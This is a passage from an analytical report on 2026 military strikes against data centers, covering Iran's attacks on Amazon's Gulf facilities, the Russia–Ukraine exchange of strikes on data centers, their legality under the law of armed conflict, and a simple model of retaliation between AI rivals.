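In April, Bahrain lost a second zone, which took Amazon's entire region there offline. On September 15, Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). So Bahrain, where Iran may not have been aiming at Amazon on March 1, ended up worse off than the UAE. Amazon doesn't expect to give its next update on Bahrain until early 2027.

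The strikes hurt some of Amazon's customers much more than they hurt Amazon. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division took in a record $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and that the company plans to invest $220 billion this year. A bank in Bahrain that kept its only records in the local region had no comparable resources to absorb the damage.

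The strikes also raised questions about projects that Iran hadn't hit. MEA Tech Watch's *Gulf AI ambitions enter a new geopolitical reality* reports that insurers and investors were reassessing the risk of building in the Gulf, and gives as examples a planned AI campus outside Abu Dhabi and a $2.7 billion data center in Saudi Arabia. If insurance becomes more expensive across the region, the strikes will have raised costs for many more data centers than Iran could hit.

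### Whether Amazon's data centers were lawful targets

Haranas reports that the Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. That is hard to reconcile with state television's claim that Iran wanted to find out what the data centers were for, which implies that Iran didn't know whether they were used for any military work.

The accusation against Amazon as a company has some basis. The US military uses Amazon's cloud to run the unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. RUSI adds that Amazon hosts the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for the US military. The military hasn't disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations.

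There is no public evidence that any military was using the Amazon data centers that Iran hit in the UAE and Bahrain. Klonowska and Schmitt think the United States would probably have hesitated to store classified data there. They find it more plausible that armed forces used the sites to run AI, because distance between a computer and its users causes delays that matter in fast-moving operations. Other armed forces have used commercial data centers abroad. An Israeli intelligence unit reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off its access in 2025.

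Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that the data centers were military objectives if an enemy's forces were using them for operations or almost certainly would. If not, they conclude, Iran broke the law of armed conflict. They add that even if the buildings were military objectives, outsiders know too little to judge whether the expected civilian harm was excessive.

Moffet and Travers call the strikes likely war crimes. They see no indication that the sites were doing military AI work or were going to. They also argue that the strikes might have been unlawful even if some servers were doing such work, because a drone can't tell an army's servers from a hospital's.

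The two articles disagree mostly about what to infer from the lack of evidence. Armed forces keep their computing arrangements secret, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that the buildings were civilian. But the strikes' legality depends on what Iran had good reason to believe when it launched the drones, and RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using these sites. If that is right, the strikes were probably unlawful, even if it later turns out that the sites were doing military work.

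To prove the strikes were war crimes, a prosecutor would also have to show what the people responsible knew and intended. RUSI leaves open whether Iran's surviving leaders or a junior commander chose the targets. The argument about hospital servers is also weaker than it looks, because on the majority view a shared building is a single military objective.

Moffet and Travers don't reach a verdict on the American and Israeli strikes, but they warn that these too may have been unlawful. That seems lenient, since there is no more public evidence of military work in the Tehran data centers than in Amazon's. Their caution is easier to defend given that they couldn't establish which of the city's 15 data centers the bombs had hit.

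Bank Sepah is a somewhat different case because it pays soldiers. The United States might call the bank's computers "war-sustaining," but a payroll has only a loose connection to the fighting. If Washington defended the strike on that ground, Iran could answer that running software for the Pentagon is more closely connected to the fighting than paying soldiers is. Iran would still have to show that the particular Amazon building ran that software.

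### What Iran was responding to

Iran gave several different reasons for attacking or threatening data centers.

| Date in 2026 | What Iran did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Struck Amazon in the UAE | Amazon's support for the US military |
| March 11 | Threatened banks and US technology companies | The strike on Bank Sepah |
| March 31 to April 2 | Named 18 companies, then claimed strikes on Amazon and Oracle | Assassinations of Iranians |
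| April 3 | Threatened the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi | President Trump's threat to bomb power and desalination plants |
| October and November | Threatened data centers across the Gulf | The possibility that the United States would attack again |

The March 1 strikes were retaliation for the American and Israeli attack in general. They weren't reciprocal in the narrow sense of hitting the same kind of target, since the first report of a bombed Iranian data center came later.

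Iran came closest to claiming a license on March 11. Within hours of the strike on Bank Sepah, Iran's military command named banks linked to the United States and Israel as targets, according to American Banker's *Iran names US banks as targets, ratcheting up cyber threat*. ARY News' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026) reports that the command's spokesman, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, called the strike "illegitimate" and said the enemy was forcing Iran's hand. Oman Observer's *Iran signals it will hit US, Israeli economic and tech targets* quotes the command as saying the enemy had given it "free rein" to attack economic centers and banks. The command told people in the region to stay a kilometer away from banks.

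Iran condemned the strike but also treated it as permission. That resembles a reprisal, but a reprisal must target the state that broke the rule, and Iran was threatening banks across the region. Its argument makes more sense as a political justification than as a legal one.

Two days later, a drone hit Dubai's financial center, where Goldman Sachs and other banks have offices, and slightly damaged one building, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Iran had been attacking Dubai since the start of the war, so it might have hit the financial center anyway. Still, the timing is consistent with Iran copying what its enemy had just done.

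Iran had hit Amazon data centers ten days before the strike on Bank Sepah, so that strike can't have given Iran the idea, but it may have led Iran to threaten more of them. Stratfor's *MENA* (2026) reports that Iran's threats on March 11 also covered Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir. Tech Newsday's *U.S. tech companies named as targets in Iran escalation warning* reports that the Iranian news agency Tasnim said Iran's legitimate targets were expanding as the conflict became an "infrastructure war." Small Wars Journal cites a count of 29 technology facilities on Iran's list of targets, in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE.

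In these statements, Iran complained that the enemy had bombed a bank, although some reports called the building a data center. This complaint was more useful to Iran, because protesting an attack on a data center would have invited the reply that Iran had attacked data centers first. Iraq had a similar problem in the 1980s, when it denounced Israel's raid on Osirak while denying its own raids on Bushehr.

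By March 31, Iran's Revolutionary Guards were accusing American technology and AI companies of helping to assassinate Iranians, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). The Guards told the companies' employees and people living nearby to leave before 8 p.m. on April 1. Al Bawaba reports that the Guards described their next strikes as disabling part of an "assassination machine."

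This is a better legal argument than the one about banks, because it concerns what the data centers do. If computers in Bahrain were helping to choose targets in Iran, the building that held them was a military objective. But the Guards listed whole companies, including Tesla and Boeing, instead of particular buildings. In the statements these outlets reported, they also gave no evidence that the Bahraini site had played any part in the killings.

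During the war, Iran attacked or threatened data centers in response to the bombing of its cities, a strike on a bank, the killing of its officials and a threat to its power plants. The United States and Israel therefore couldn't have protected Amazon's data centers just by sparing Iran's.

### Why Iran struck an American company in the Gulf

Iran could reach Amazon's sites in the Gulf but not those in the United States. RUSI suggests three motives for hitting them, which could all have applied. Iran wanted to hurt the Gulf states, which had invested heavily in attracting American technology companies and in looking like a safe place to do business. It may also have hoped to disrupt military computing or learn something about it. And it wanted ordinary people to feel the war when their banking and payment apps stopped working. Iran could have damaged the Gulf's reputation by attacking any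 foreign data center there, including those of Chinese companies such as Alibaba. Attacking American technology companies also put pressure on President Trump, because they drive much of the growth in the US stock market.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* describes Iran's attacks on the Gulf monarchies as an attempt to push the United States toward a ceasefire. Iran couldn't match American and Israeli air power, but it could harm neighboring countries, whose governments could then put pressure on Washington. Statement calls this approach "horizontal escalation," which means spreading a war to more places and kinds of target instead of hitting the existing ones harder.

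Iran's strikes hit states that had not joined the attack on it. The UAE and Bahrain host American bases, and Klonowska and Schmitt accept that a strike on those bases would raise its own questions about Iran's rights against an enemy on neutral soil. But Amazon's data centers were commercial buildings, and in their view, Iran's bombardment of such targets undeniably started separate armed conflicts with both countries. To justify the strikes as self-defense, Iran would have to explain how an attack by the United States and Israel entitled it to bomb a commercial building in the UAE.

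It's hard to say whether the pressure worked. The two sides later reached a truce, but Iran was also blocking most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which probably mattered far more to the world economy than Amazon's outages. By early August the truce had collapsed, and Iranian missiles had hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again.

### Stargate UAE and the threat of another round

On April 3, Iran threatened OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus is much more like the AI data centers that strategists worry about than Amazon's Gulf sites, which mostly served ordinary cloud customers. Zolfaghari released a video with satellite images of the campus and the message "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." According to Small Wars Journal, he said Iran would strike it if Trump carried out his threat to bomb Iranian power plants and desalination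 plants.

Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt cluster of AI chips within a planned five-gigawatt campus. The full campus would have about a quarter of the combined capacity of all the AI data centers Epoch AI was tracking in July 2026. The developer, the Emirati company G42, expects the first 200 megawatts to start running this year.

Iran repeated the threat to data centers in the fall, after the United States rejected its latest proposal for ending the war. Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned on October 11 that "cables, data centers, AI facilities and other sites in the region" would be at risk if heavy fighting resumed, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). In *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), the Iranian state outlet PressTV presented this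 as a response to possible American aggression. By October 23, Iran was also threatening oil facilities in seven Gulf countries, according to *Иран пригрозил ударами по дата-центрам в Персидском заливе* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Ведомости.

Rezaei went further in a CNN interview at the end of November. He said that attacks on the data centers could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" and that no American family's investments would escape, according to *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026).

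That is surely an exaggeration. The Gulf holds a small part of the world's AI compute, and Amazon's cloud business had a record quarter just after the first attacks. A large strike on Stargate might still frighten investors who had counted on building in the region, and the resulting loss in stock market value could be far greater than the value of the buildings.

Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, thinks the warning should be taken seriously. He thinks Rezaei was addressing Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha as well as Washington, and wanted them to talk the United States out of another attack. Krieg's comments appear in *伊朗警告：再开战将重击美国经济命脉*, an article in China's *Global Times* (文, 2026). He expects the threat to change where Gulf states build data centers and how much they pay for them, but not to end their ambitions.

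### How governments responded

*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in September that the UAE was quietly revising the five-gigawatt project, according to six people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters. Instead of one ten-square-mile campus, the UAE would build a network of smaller, better protected sites, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026).

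The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026) cites people familiar with the plan, who said the first phase would go ahead with added protection and the rest would probably be spread over several locations. Officials were considering underground halls, missile and drone defenses, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling. They might put the most sensitive facilities, such as military data centers, inside mountains.

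G42 says only that construction is on schedule and that it keeps the details under review. If the UAE moves military computing into separate mountain sites, its civilian data centers will also be harder to attack lawfully, because an enemy will find it harder to claim that soldiers use them.

Other Gulf projects have continued too. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* says the region's richest states are still building, and G42 told The Next Web that its "conviction has only deepened." The *Global Times* article says that Microsoft promised in September to invest more than $10 billion in the Middle East by 2030. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* concludes that Iran tried to scare off investors and failed.

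That conclusion may be too strong. Companies that have already invested have good reason to sound confident, and the UAE wouldn't be redesigning its largest AI project if nothing had changed. A dispersed and partly buried campus will presumably cost more than the original. Even if Iran failed to stop the Gulf's AI projects, it may have made them less attractive than projects in Texas or Norway.

Gulf governments had hoped that hosting American AI through those projects would give Washington a larger stake in defending their countries, but it also gave Iran a reason to attack them.

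The United States reportedly bombed data centers in Tehran. If Moffet and Travers are right about the motive, it was responding to the attacks on Amazon. On March 2, the day after the first attacks, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained about "stupid rules of engagement." He wasn't talking about data centers, but Moffet and Travers fear that such language from the strongest military power weakens the protection of data centers everywhere.

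The United States has since been cautious about attacking Iran again. According to the *Global Times* article, Trump told the news site Axios on November 29 that nobody should do so until Israel had formed a stable government. He could change his mind at any time, and the day before the February attack he claimed to be undecided even though he had already given the order.

Some people did condemn attacks on data centers as such. Moffet and Travers argue that the law generally prohibits them and that states should keep military computing out of civilian buildings. The digital rights group SMEX warned about the precedent. Objections from governments would do more to shape customary law, but only if governments objected to data centers being targeted at all. If the UAE protested only that Iran had bombed its territory, the same protest would apply to an attack on an airport or a hotel. The United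 States would have trouble objecting to attacks on data centers in general after its own reported strikes in Tehran.

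## Russia and Ukraine strike each other's data centers, 2026

Russia began attacking Ukrainian data centers in September 2026, and Ukraine attacked data centers in Russia in October. This is the most direct test of reciprocity so far, because Ukraine chose the same kind of target as Russia had, and its president said it was hitting back. Iran's case was less clear, since Iran hit Amazon data centers before anyone is known to have bombed an Iranian one.

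| Date in 2026 | Attacker | Target |
|---|---|---|
| September 11 | Russia | Data centers in and around Kyiv |
| September 18 | Russia | De Novo, Kyiv |
| September 23–29 | Russia | Many data centers and internet providers, mostly in Kyiv |
| October 8 | Ukraine | Yandex, Sasovo |
| October 9 | Ukraine | Yandex, Kaluga |
| October 11 | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir |
| October 14 | Ukraine | Sberbank, Balakovo |
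| October 16 | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir again |
| October 18 | Ukraine | VKontakte, St. Petersburg |
| October 19 | Russia | Datagroup |
| December 2–3 | Russia | Data centers in Dnipro and Vyshhorod |

### Russia's campaign in September

On September 11, Russia's Defense Ministry reported strikes on data centers in the Kyiv area, according to the Russian technology site CNews. The attacks became much heavier in the last week of the month. *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site NV, reports that on September 23 Russia damaged data centers housing the equipment of two internet providers, and about 100,000 households in Kyiv had trouble getting online. Another strike damaged a building where providers exchange traffic, interrupting service as far away as Vinnytsia. Over the next two days Russia destroyed a data center used by the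 hosting company MiroHost and damaged several others.

By October 8, Russia had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies, according to *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a 'forced digital detox.'* (2026) by Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet.

Most of these sites were small operations compared with an AI campus. Their owners were mainly internet providers and web hosts, and some were in ordinary office buildings. Ukraine has thousands of internet providers, so losing one site rarely cuts off many people for long. Datagroup, a telecommunications company, kept its services running from backup sites after a strike on September 25. Another company, Cosmonova, had to shut down a data center, which interrupted the broadcasts of several television channels.

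Ukraine had also moved its most important data out of reach years earlier. DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026), by researchers at Aalto University in Finland, explains that the government moved core systems to American cloud providers in the first months of the 2022 invasion, and that the country's largest bank reportedly did the same.

On September 26, Russia's Defense Ministry justified the attacks by saying the data centers handled intelligence for Ukraine's military. The next day it posted a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox" and the comment "Mandatory!", according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026). The ministry used the same phrase in a statement about two Kyiv data centers run by Omega Telecom and Kyivstar. It said they had supplied fast internet to Ukrainian troops, Xinhua's *Russian Defense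 Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026) reports.

If a data center was processing military intelligence, it was a military objective. The ministry published no evidence of such processing in the statements these outlets reported. Oleksandr Fedienko, who heads a Ukrainian parliamentary subcommittee on cybersecurity, said the authorities had seen no sign of damage to military communications. But he would have had good reason to hide such damage, and DIESL notes that Ukrainian forces reportedly use the internet for some tactical communications. So the ministry's claim may be true of some buildings.

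But it probably doesn't explain the whole campaign. According to NV, the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, concluded that Russia mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's economy and civilian services. It thought Russia was looking for other ways to win because its 2026 offensives had failed. Commentators in the Russian media gave various military reasons. According to Lenta.ru, which cited the Russian news site MK.RU, one said that the aim was to hamper an AI system used by the Ukrainian military and the links between its units. Another told the state outlet Sputnik that the data centers also supported cyberattacks and scams inside Russia.

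### Why Ukraine struck Yandex

On the night of October 8, Ukrainian drones set fire to a Yandex data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. President Zelensky explained the attack to journalists the same day. "We hit back," he said in Meduza's translation. "I can't give you all the details." He added that Russia was still hitting Ukraine's data centers.

The timing supports him, because the strike came about two weeks after Russia's attacks became frequent, and it opened a new campaign. In *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, Benson (2026) writes that Ukraine had spent months attacking facilities vital to Russia's largest businesses but had not previously attacked their data centers as a strategy.

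Benson's account suggests that economic pressure was a second motive. Ukraine had already hit oil refineries and the warehouses of the online retailers Wildberries and Ozon. Yandex was an obvious next target because it provides Russians with services ranging from taxis to email and hosts more than 50,000 businesses in its cloud.

Hitting Yandex's data centers also had the advantage of hurting the Russian economy without affecting the price of fuel. ABC News' *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026) reports that President Trump had been urging Zelensky for weeks to stop attacking Russian energy facilities, and blamed those attacks for high American diesel prices. But no Ukrainian official is known to have given fuel prices as a reason for striking data centers, and Ukraine hadn't stopped hitting oil facilities.

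A third possible motive was to damage Russian AI. Sasovo housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, and the Balakovo site was an AI hub for Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) described the Balakovo strike as an attack on Russia's AI ambitions. Ukraine would also have had a military reason to slow Russian AI. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* (2026) reported that Russia had announced plans to share data from drone attacks with developers to train AI models.

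The evidence for this motive is weaker. Yandex's supercomputers share buildings with its ordinary cloud services, so a planner who wanted only to disrupt taxis and banking could have picked the same sites. Ukraine also struck a data center serving VKontakte, a social network. In the remarks journalists reported on October 8, Zelensky talked about retaliation, not AI.

The three motives are largely compatible. Russia's strikes best explain why Ukraine attacked data centers in October, and the wider economic campaign best explains why it chose Yandex and Sberbank. Ukraine might well have attacked data centers eventually anyway, since it kept adding new kinds of economic target. In that case, Russia's strikes brought the attack forward and gave Zelensky an easy way to justify it.

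Russia's own campaign is harder to explain by reciprocity, because Ukraine isn't known to have bombed any Russian data centers before September. Russia may instead have been following the precedent of Iran's attacks on Amazon, though no Russian official is known to have cited them. Yuri Kolotaev, a political scientist at St. Petersburg State University, told Lenta.ru in December that Iran's attacks might have influenced Ukraine's choice of targets. But Ukraine had a much closer example in the strikes Russia had just carried out on Ukrainian data centers, so if Iran's attacks influenced either country, it was more likely Russia.

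### How each side described the same kind of target

Rodion Miroshnik, a Russian Foreign Ministry envoy, called Ukraine's strikes terrorist. He said Russia's data centers were civilian because they provided communications and services to civilians, according to Lenta.ru. Two weeks earlier, Sputnik's *Russia's Methodical Data Center Strikes Wiping Out Ukraine's Dual-Use Digital Infrastructure* (2026) had called Ukrainian sites, which also served civilians, dual-use rather than civilian.

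The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, since a Ukrainian data center might do military work while a Russian one does not. But Miroshnik's reason doesn't establish that difference, because a building can serve civilians and soldiers at once, and if serving civilians is enough to protect Yandex, it protects Cosmonova too.

Ukraine's position had a similar weakness. Its foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Russia was attacking data centers to terrorize civilians and to cut off the networks that carry air raid alerts. Ukraine then disrupted services for far more civilians in Russia. Zelensky didn't make the relevant legal argument, that Yandex's sites were helping the Russian army. Russia's earlier strikes couldn't make those sites military objectives, and the treaty ban on reprisals against civilian objects binds both countries.

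Zelensky's explanation worked better politically. He could say that Russia had started it, which was true of data centers, so Miroshnik's protest was easy to dismiss. Trump did criticize Ukraine that week, but over diesel prices and its failure to make a peace deal. This suggests that Ukraine lost little support in Washington by hitting data centers. The evidence is weak, because Trump was already so unhappy with Zelensky that another complaint might have been hard to notice.

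### What the strikes did in Russia

Ukraine hit far fewer data centers than Russia did but caused much more disruption. The Sasovo data center shut down completely, and users reported problems with Russian Railways, T-Bank, the mobile operator MegaFon and the classified-ads site Avito. The next day drones disabled several modules of Yandex's data center in Kaluga. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) reports that the drones' manufacturer, Fire Point, called it Yandex's largest, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts. On October 11 another attack halted the Vladimir site.

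Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centers, but not three in four days, according to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). Some arbitration courts reportedly had to cancel or postpone hearings. DIESL reports that the outages also affected airport websites and glucose monitors.

People outside Russia lost services too. Taxi and food delivery apps failed in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, and users in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia reported similar problems. DIESL estimates that about 11 percent of public-sector internet domains in Tajikistan used Yandex for email in 2025.

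Russia was this vulnerable partly because of its own policies. Its laws require companies to store Russians' personal data inside the country, and sanctions have made foreign cloud services hard to use. Both pushed customers toward Yandex and a few other domestic firms, which run a small number of very large sites. Russia is much larger than Ukraine, but it had more to lose in this exchange because its data was more concentrated. So when Zelensky spoke of responding in kind, he was describing the type of target rather than the amount of damage.

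The strikes seem to have done less harm to the Russian state than to Russian customers. DIESL found that only about 5 percent of the Russian public-sector domains it sampled depended directly on Yandex for email or delivering web pages. Others may depend on it indirectly, but the government evidently keeps most of its critical systems elsewhere. That makes it harder to argue that bombing Yandex hindered Russia's war effort, except by damaging the economy.

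Most experts whom the Associated Press consulted in October expected repairs to take months, if not years. Another early estimate, from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, was that replacing the damaged equipment would take about six months. DIESL says some capacity will reportedly never return. OBrien took Russia's efforts to play down the damage as a sign of worry. He may be right, but a government would also describe the damage as minor if it was.

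The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that most services were working again by November, although full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex had restored access to about 97 percent of the affected cloud data and permanently lost the other 3 percent.

The Moscow Times also says that the sites Ukraine hit in October made up roughly 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity. That is unlikely to be a share of the 4.2 gigawatts counted by the national grid operator, since 11 percent of that would be about 460 megawatts. If Yandex's largest site has 63 megawatts, the three sites together have less than 190. The 11 percent figure presumably leaves out cryptocurrency mines, which account for a large share of the national total and can't host banks or government services.

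The harm to Russian AI is harder to judge. Mikhail Klimarev, head of the activist group Internet Protection Society, said the strikes left Russia far behind in the AI race. He may be overstating their effect, since The Moscow Times notes that Russian AI companies were already struggling to get enough chips and electricity. Yandex said on October 8 that it didn't yet know whether it could restore the equipment at Sasovo, so the condition of the two supercomputers there remains unclear.

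The strike on Sberbank's Balakovo facility may have done little immediate harm. The Kyiv Independent describes the facility as still under construction, so destroying part of it would delay Sberbank's future AI capacity but wouldn't interrupt much that was already running.

### Whether the attacks stopped

Ukraine's retaliation did not stop Russia from attacking data centers. On October 13, Argumenty i Fakty, a Russian weekly, described new strikes on Ukrainian data centers as payback for Yandex. On October 19, a ballistic missile destroyed one of Datagroup's data centers, according to NV's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). Datagroup again kept serving its customers from backup sites.

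The strikes continued in December. Russia said on December 2 that its drones had hit a data center in Dnipro that processed intelligence and satellite images for Ukraine's forces, CNews reported. The next day Russia claimed a strike on another in Vyshhorod, just north of Kyiv, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper.

It is less certain whether the attacks increased. The Kyiv Independent wrote in November that Russia had "increasingly targeted" Ukraine's digital infrastructure since September 23. But no one has published a week-by-week count, and much of the growth may have come before Ukraine's first strike. The missile that destroyed Datagroup's site was heavier than the drones Russia had mostly been using against data centers, but a single missile isn't much evidence of a change in policy.

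Even a clear increase could have had other causes. The Associated Press reported that Russia stepped up attacks on Ukrainian infrastructure generally as winter approached, taking advantage of a shortage of American Patriot interceptors. Russia might have hit more data centers that fall even if Ukraine had done nothing. Fear for its own data centers might also have kept it from hitting even more. Russia clearly hadn't been deterred from attacking data centers eight weeks after Ukraine's first strike, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

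The Ukrainian strikes with firm dates all took place between October 8 and October 18. Ukraine probably didn't deliberately pause after that, because Hyatt (2026), in *Putin orders Russian data centers to reserve capacity*, wrote in early November that Ukraine was still targeting Russian data centers. If Ukraine did pause, Russia didn't pause in response.

Neither government is publicly known to have offered to stop hitting data centers if the other did, although American envoys were arranging peace talks that fall. Russia had more to gain from such a deal because it was more exposed, but proposing one would have meant admitting how much the strikes hurt. Ukraine had less reason to agree, since these strikes harmed Russia much more than they harmed Ukraine. India and Pakistan's agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations was much more even.

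The exchange also made it harder to say who was retaliating. Zelensky said Ukraine was responding to Russia's attacks, and within a week a Russian newspaper called Russia's attacks a response to Ukraine's. Once both sides can describe their next strike as a response, who struck first does little to restrain either. Kolotaev told Lenta.ru that each new strike was another step up the escalation ladder.

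### How Russia tried to protect its data centers

Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, called Ukraine's attacks "unprecedented" and planned to protect other Yandex sites with the Defense Ministry's help (Feoktistov, 2026, *Russia Has Backed Itself into a Corner*). On October 25, Kommersant described guidelines from Shadayev's ministry. They recommend putting data centers underground, hiding them from the air, and adding reinforced walls, electronic jamming and drone defenses (Heins, 2026, *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes*).

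The guidelines sort data centers into three tiers. The top tier covers strategic sites whose loss could interrupt key government functions for an hour or more. The middle tier covers sites that matter to a region or to the economy, where outages could last four hours or more. The bottom tier covers ordinary corporate data centers. The governor of Kemerovo, a coal-mining region in Siberia, suggested using old open-pit mines and quarries.

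Data centers in Siberia would also be much farther from Ukraine. A former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business estimates that about 80 percent of Russia's data centers are in Moscow and the surrounding region, within range of Ukraine's drones. But Russia can't move or bury existing data centers quickly, so these measures will do little to protect them this winter.

The Kyiv Independent reports growing demand from companies for space in foreign data centers, especially in Kazakhstan. Russia's own cloud capacity was nearly 90 percent occupied. Some companies were moving their services abroad, while others wanted only a backup there. Kolotaev suggested that the Russian state do something similar by setting up "data embassies" in other countries, according to Lenta.ru.

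Ukraine would find it much harder to attack Russian data in Kazakhstan, because that would mean bombing a country that has done nothing to it. Ukraine's data in European and American data centers has similar protection from Russia. But Russia's laws on keeping data in the country limit how much its companies can store abroad, as Ukraine has done.

On November 2, President Putin responded mainly by ordering private Russian data centers to reserve 10 percent of their capacity for government computing. A new commission can demand that capacity, and the owner must make it available within 24 hours.

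This could make commercial data centers somewhat easier to justify as targets. On the majority view of the law, military use of even a small part of a building makes the whole building a military objective, so 10 percent would be enough. Ukraine could also argue that a data center has a military purpose before the military uses it, because the government has already arranged to take over part of it.

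But the decree reserves capacity for the state, and most government computing isn't military. A tax office that moves its records to a Yandex site doesn't make the site a military objective. Ukraine would need evidence that the armed forces were using the reserved capacity, or that Russia intended them to. Even then, the rule of proportionality would still apply.

The decree probably matters more politically. Miroshnik had defended Russia's data centers as civilian, which is harder to argue when the government can requisition part of any of them within a day. A Ukrainian spokesman could cite the decree without proving anything about a particular building. The decree can't explain Ukraine's choice of targets in October, though, because Putin signed it two weeks after the strike on VKontakte.

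Russia could have reduced this problem by reserving space only for civilian agencies and keeping military computing in separate buildings, much as South Korea does. A data center that takes over important government work could also move into a higher tier under the ministry's guidelines, which might bring it better defenses but give Ukraine more reason to attack it.

### Applying the case to AI rivals

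This war makes retaliation look easier than it would be between two states at peace. Russia's full-scale invasion had begun more than four and a half years earlier, and the two countries were already bombing each other almost every night, so also striking data centers added little risk.

Both sides were also attacking many other kinds of target, so nobody can isolate the effect of one side's strikes on data centers from the effect of everything else the two were doing to each other. On the night of September 29, Russia claimed strikes on two Kyiv data centers, a missile warehouse, a drone factory, a power substation and ships at Odesa, according to Xinhua's *Russia strikes 2 Kiev data centers, missile depot in overnight attack* (2026). Ukraine hit missile and rocket fuel facilities around the same time as it hit Yandex's Kaluga site.

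Russia's nuclear weapons didn't protect Yandex, which is relevant to a rivalry between the United States and China because each would rely partly on nuclear weapons to keep its data centers safe. But Ukraine had been striking inside Russia for years and knew roughly what Russia would tolerate. A government considering its first attack on a nuclear power would lack that experience.

The AI at stake was also much less important. Yandex's Kaluga site has 63 megawatts of power, about a fifteenth of what Colossus 2 in Memphis had reached by June. Nobody expected Yandex to produce a model that would let Russia dominate the world. A leading AI power that lost its main training campus might retaliate much harder than Ukraine did, or it might hold back because it had more to lose.

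Distance also matters. Yandex's Vladimir site is about 500 kilometers from the Ukrainian border, close enough that Ukraine could reach it with long-range drones twice in a week. China would need a very different kind of weapon to hit a data center in Texas.

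## Whether a first strike deters retaliation or makes it likelier

Ukraine's strikes on Yandex didn't stop Russia from hitting Ukrainian data centers, but the two countries were already at war. If a state destroys a rival's data center in peacetime, the rival might hold back for fear of starting a war. The attack might also make the rival angrier and give it a better excuse to retaliate and less reason to trust the attacker.

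### The case that a strike deters

Before A strikes, B has good reason to doubt that A would risk a war over a data center, as Wildeford and Delaney argue. Once A has taken that risk, B will probably believe A if it threatens to answer retaliation by destroying a second data center. Hendrycks and Khoja expect milder sabotage to work in a similar way. They write that when talks have failed, early attacks "act as a message that a line has been crossed."

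A's strike may also leave B less able to fight. If B's armed forces used the data center to choose targets, B's reply will be slower and less accurate. If B only trained commercial models there, it can still fire its missiles, but it has lost billions of dollars and perhaps its place in the AI race. It may prefer to protect what remains. B might then do best to protest, seek sympathy, and rebuild somewhere harder to hit.

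In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller considers preventing attacks on AI projects by making peace more rewarding than attacking, in addition to denial and punishment. If A strikes first, its threats of punishment become more believable, but peace looks less rewarding to B.

### The case that a strike provokes

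If B had struck before A did, it would have been the first country to bomb a rival's AI data center in peacetime, and it could have expected sanctions and angry allies. After A's strike, A can hardly call such an attack unthinkable, and governments that said little about that strike would find it awkward to punish B for copying it.

B's leaders would also face demands for revenge at home, and would look weak if they did nothing. They would have learned that restraint didn't protect B, which lost its data center without having attacked anyone. And if A struck because it feared B's next model, it would have the same reason to strike again when B rebuilt.

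In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) think preventive war over AI is unlikely, but more likely when a state is trying to preserve its own monopoly on human-level AI than when it is trying to stop a rival from gaining one. If A is trying to preserve a monopoly, one strike won't be enough, because the monopoly ends as soon as anyone catches up. B could then expect more attacks however peacefully it behaved.

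### A simple model of B's choice

Suppose B compares what it would gain by retaliating with what retaliation would cost. Call the gain G. It includes slowing A's AI project and satisfying B's own public. The political cost, D, includes sanctions and lost allies. R is what B would lose if A struck again. B multiplies R by the added chance that A strikes again *because* B retaliated. B therefore retaliates if:

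G > D + (R × added chance of another strike)

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these quantities. G is 40 and R is 50 throughout.

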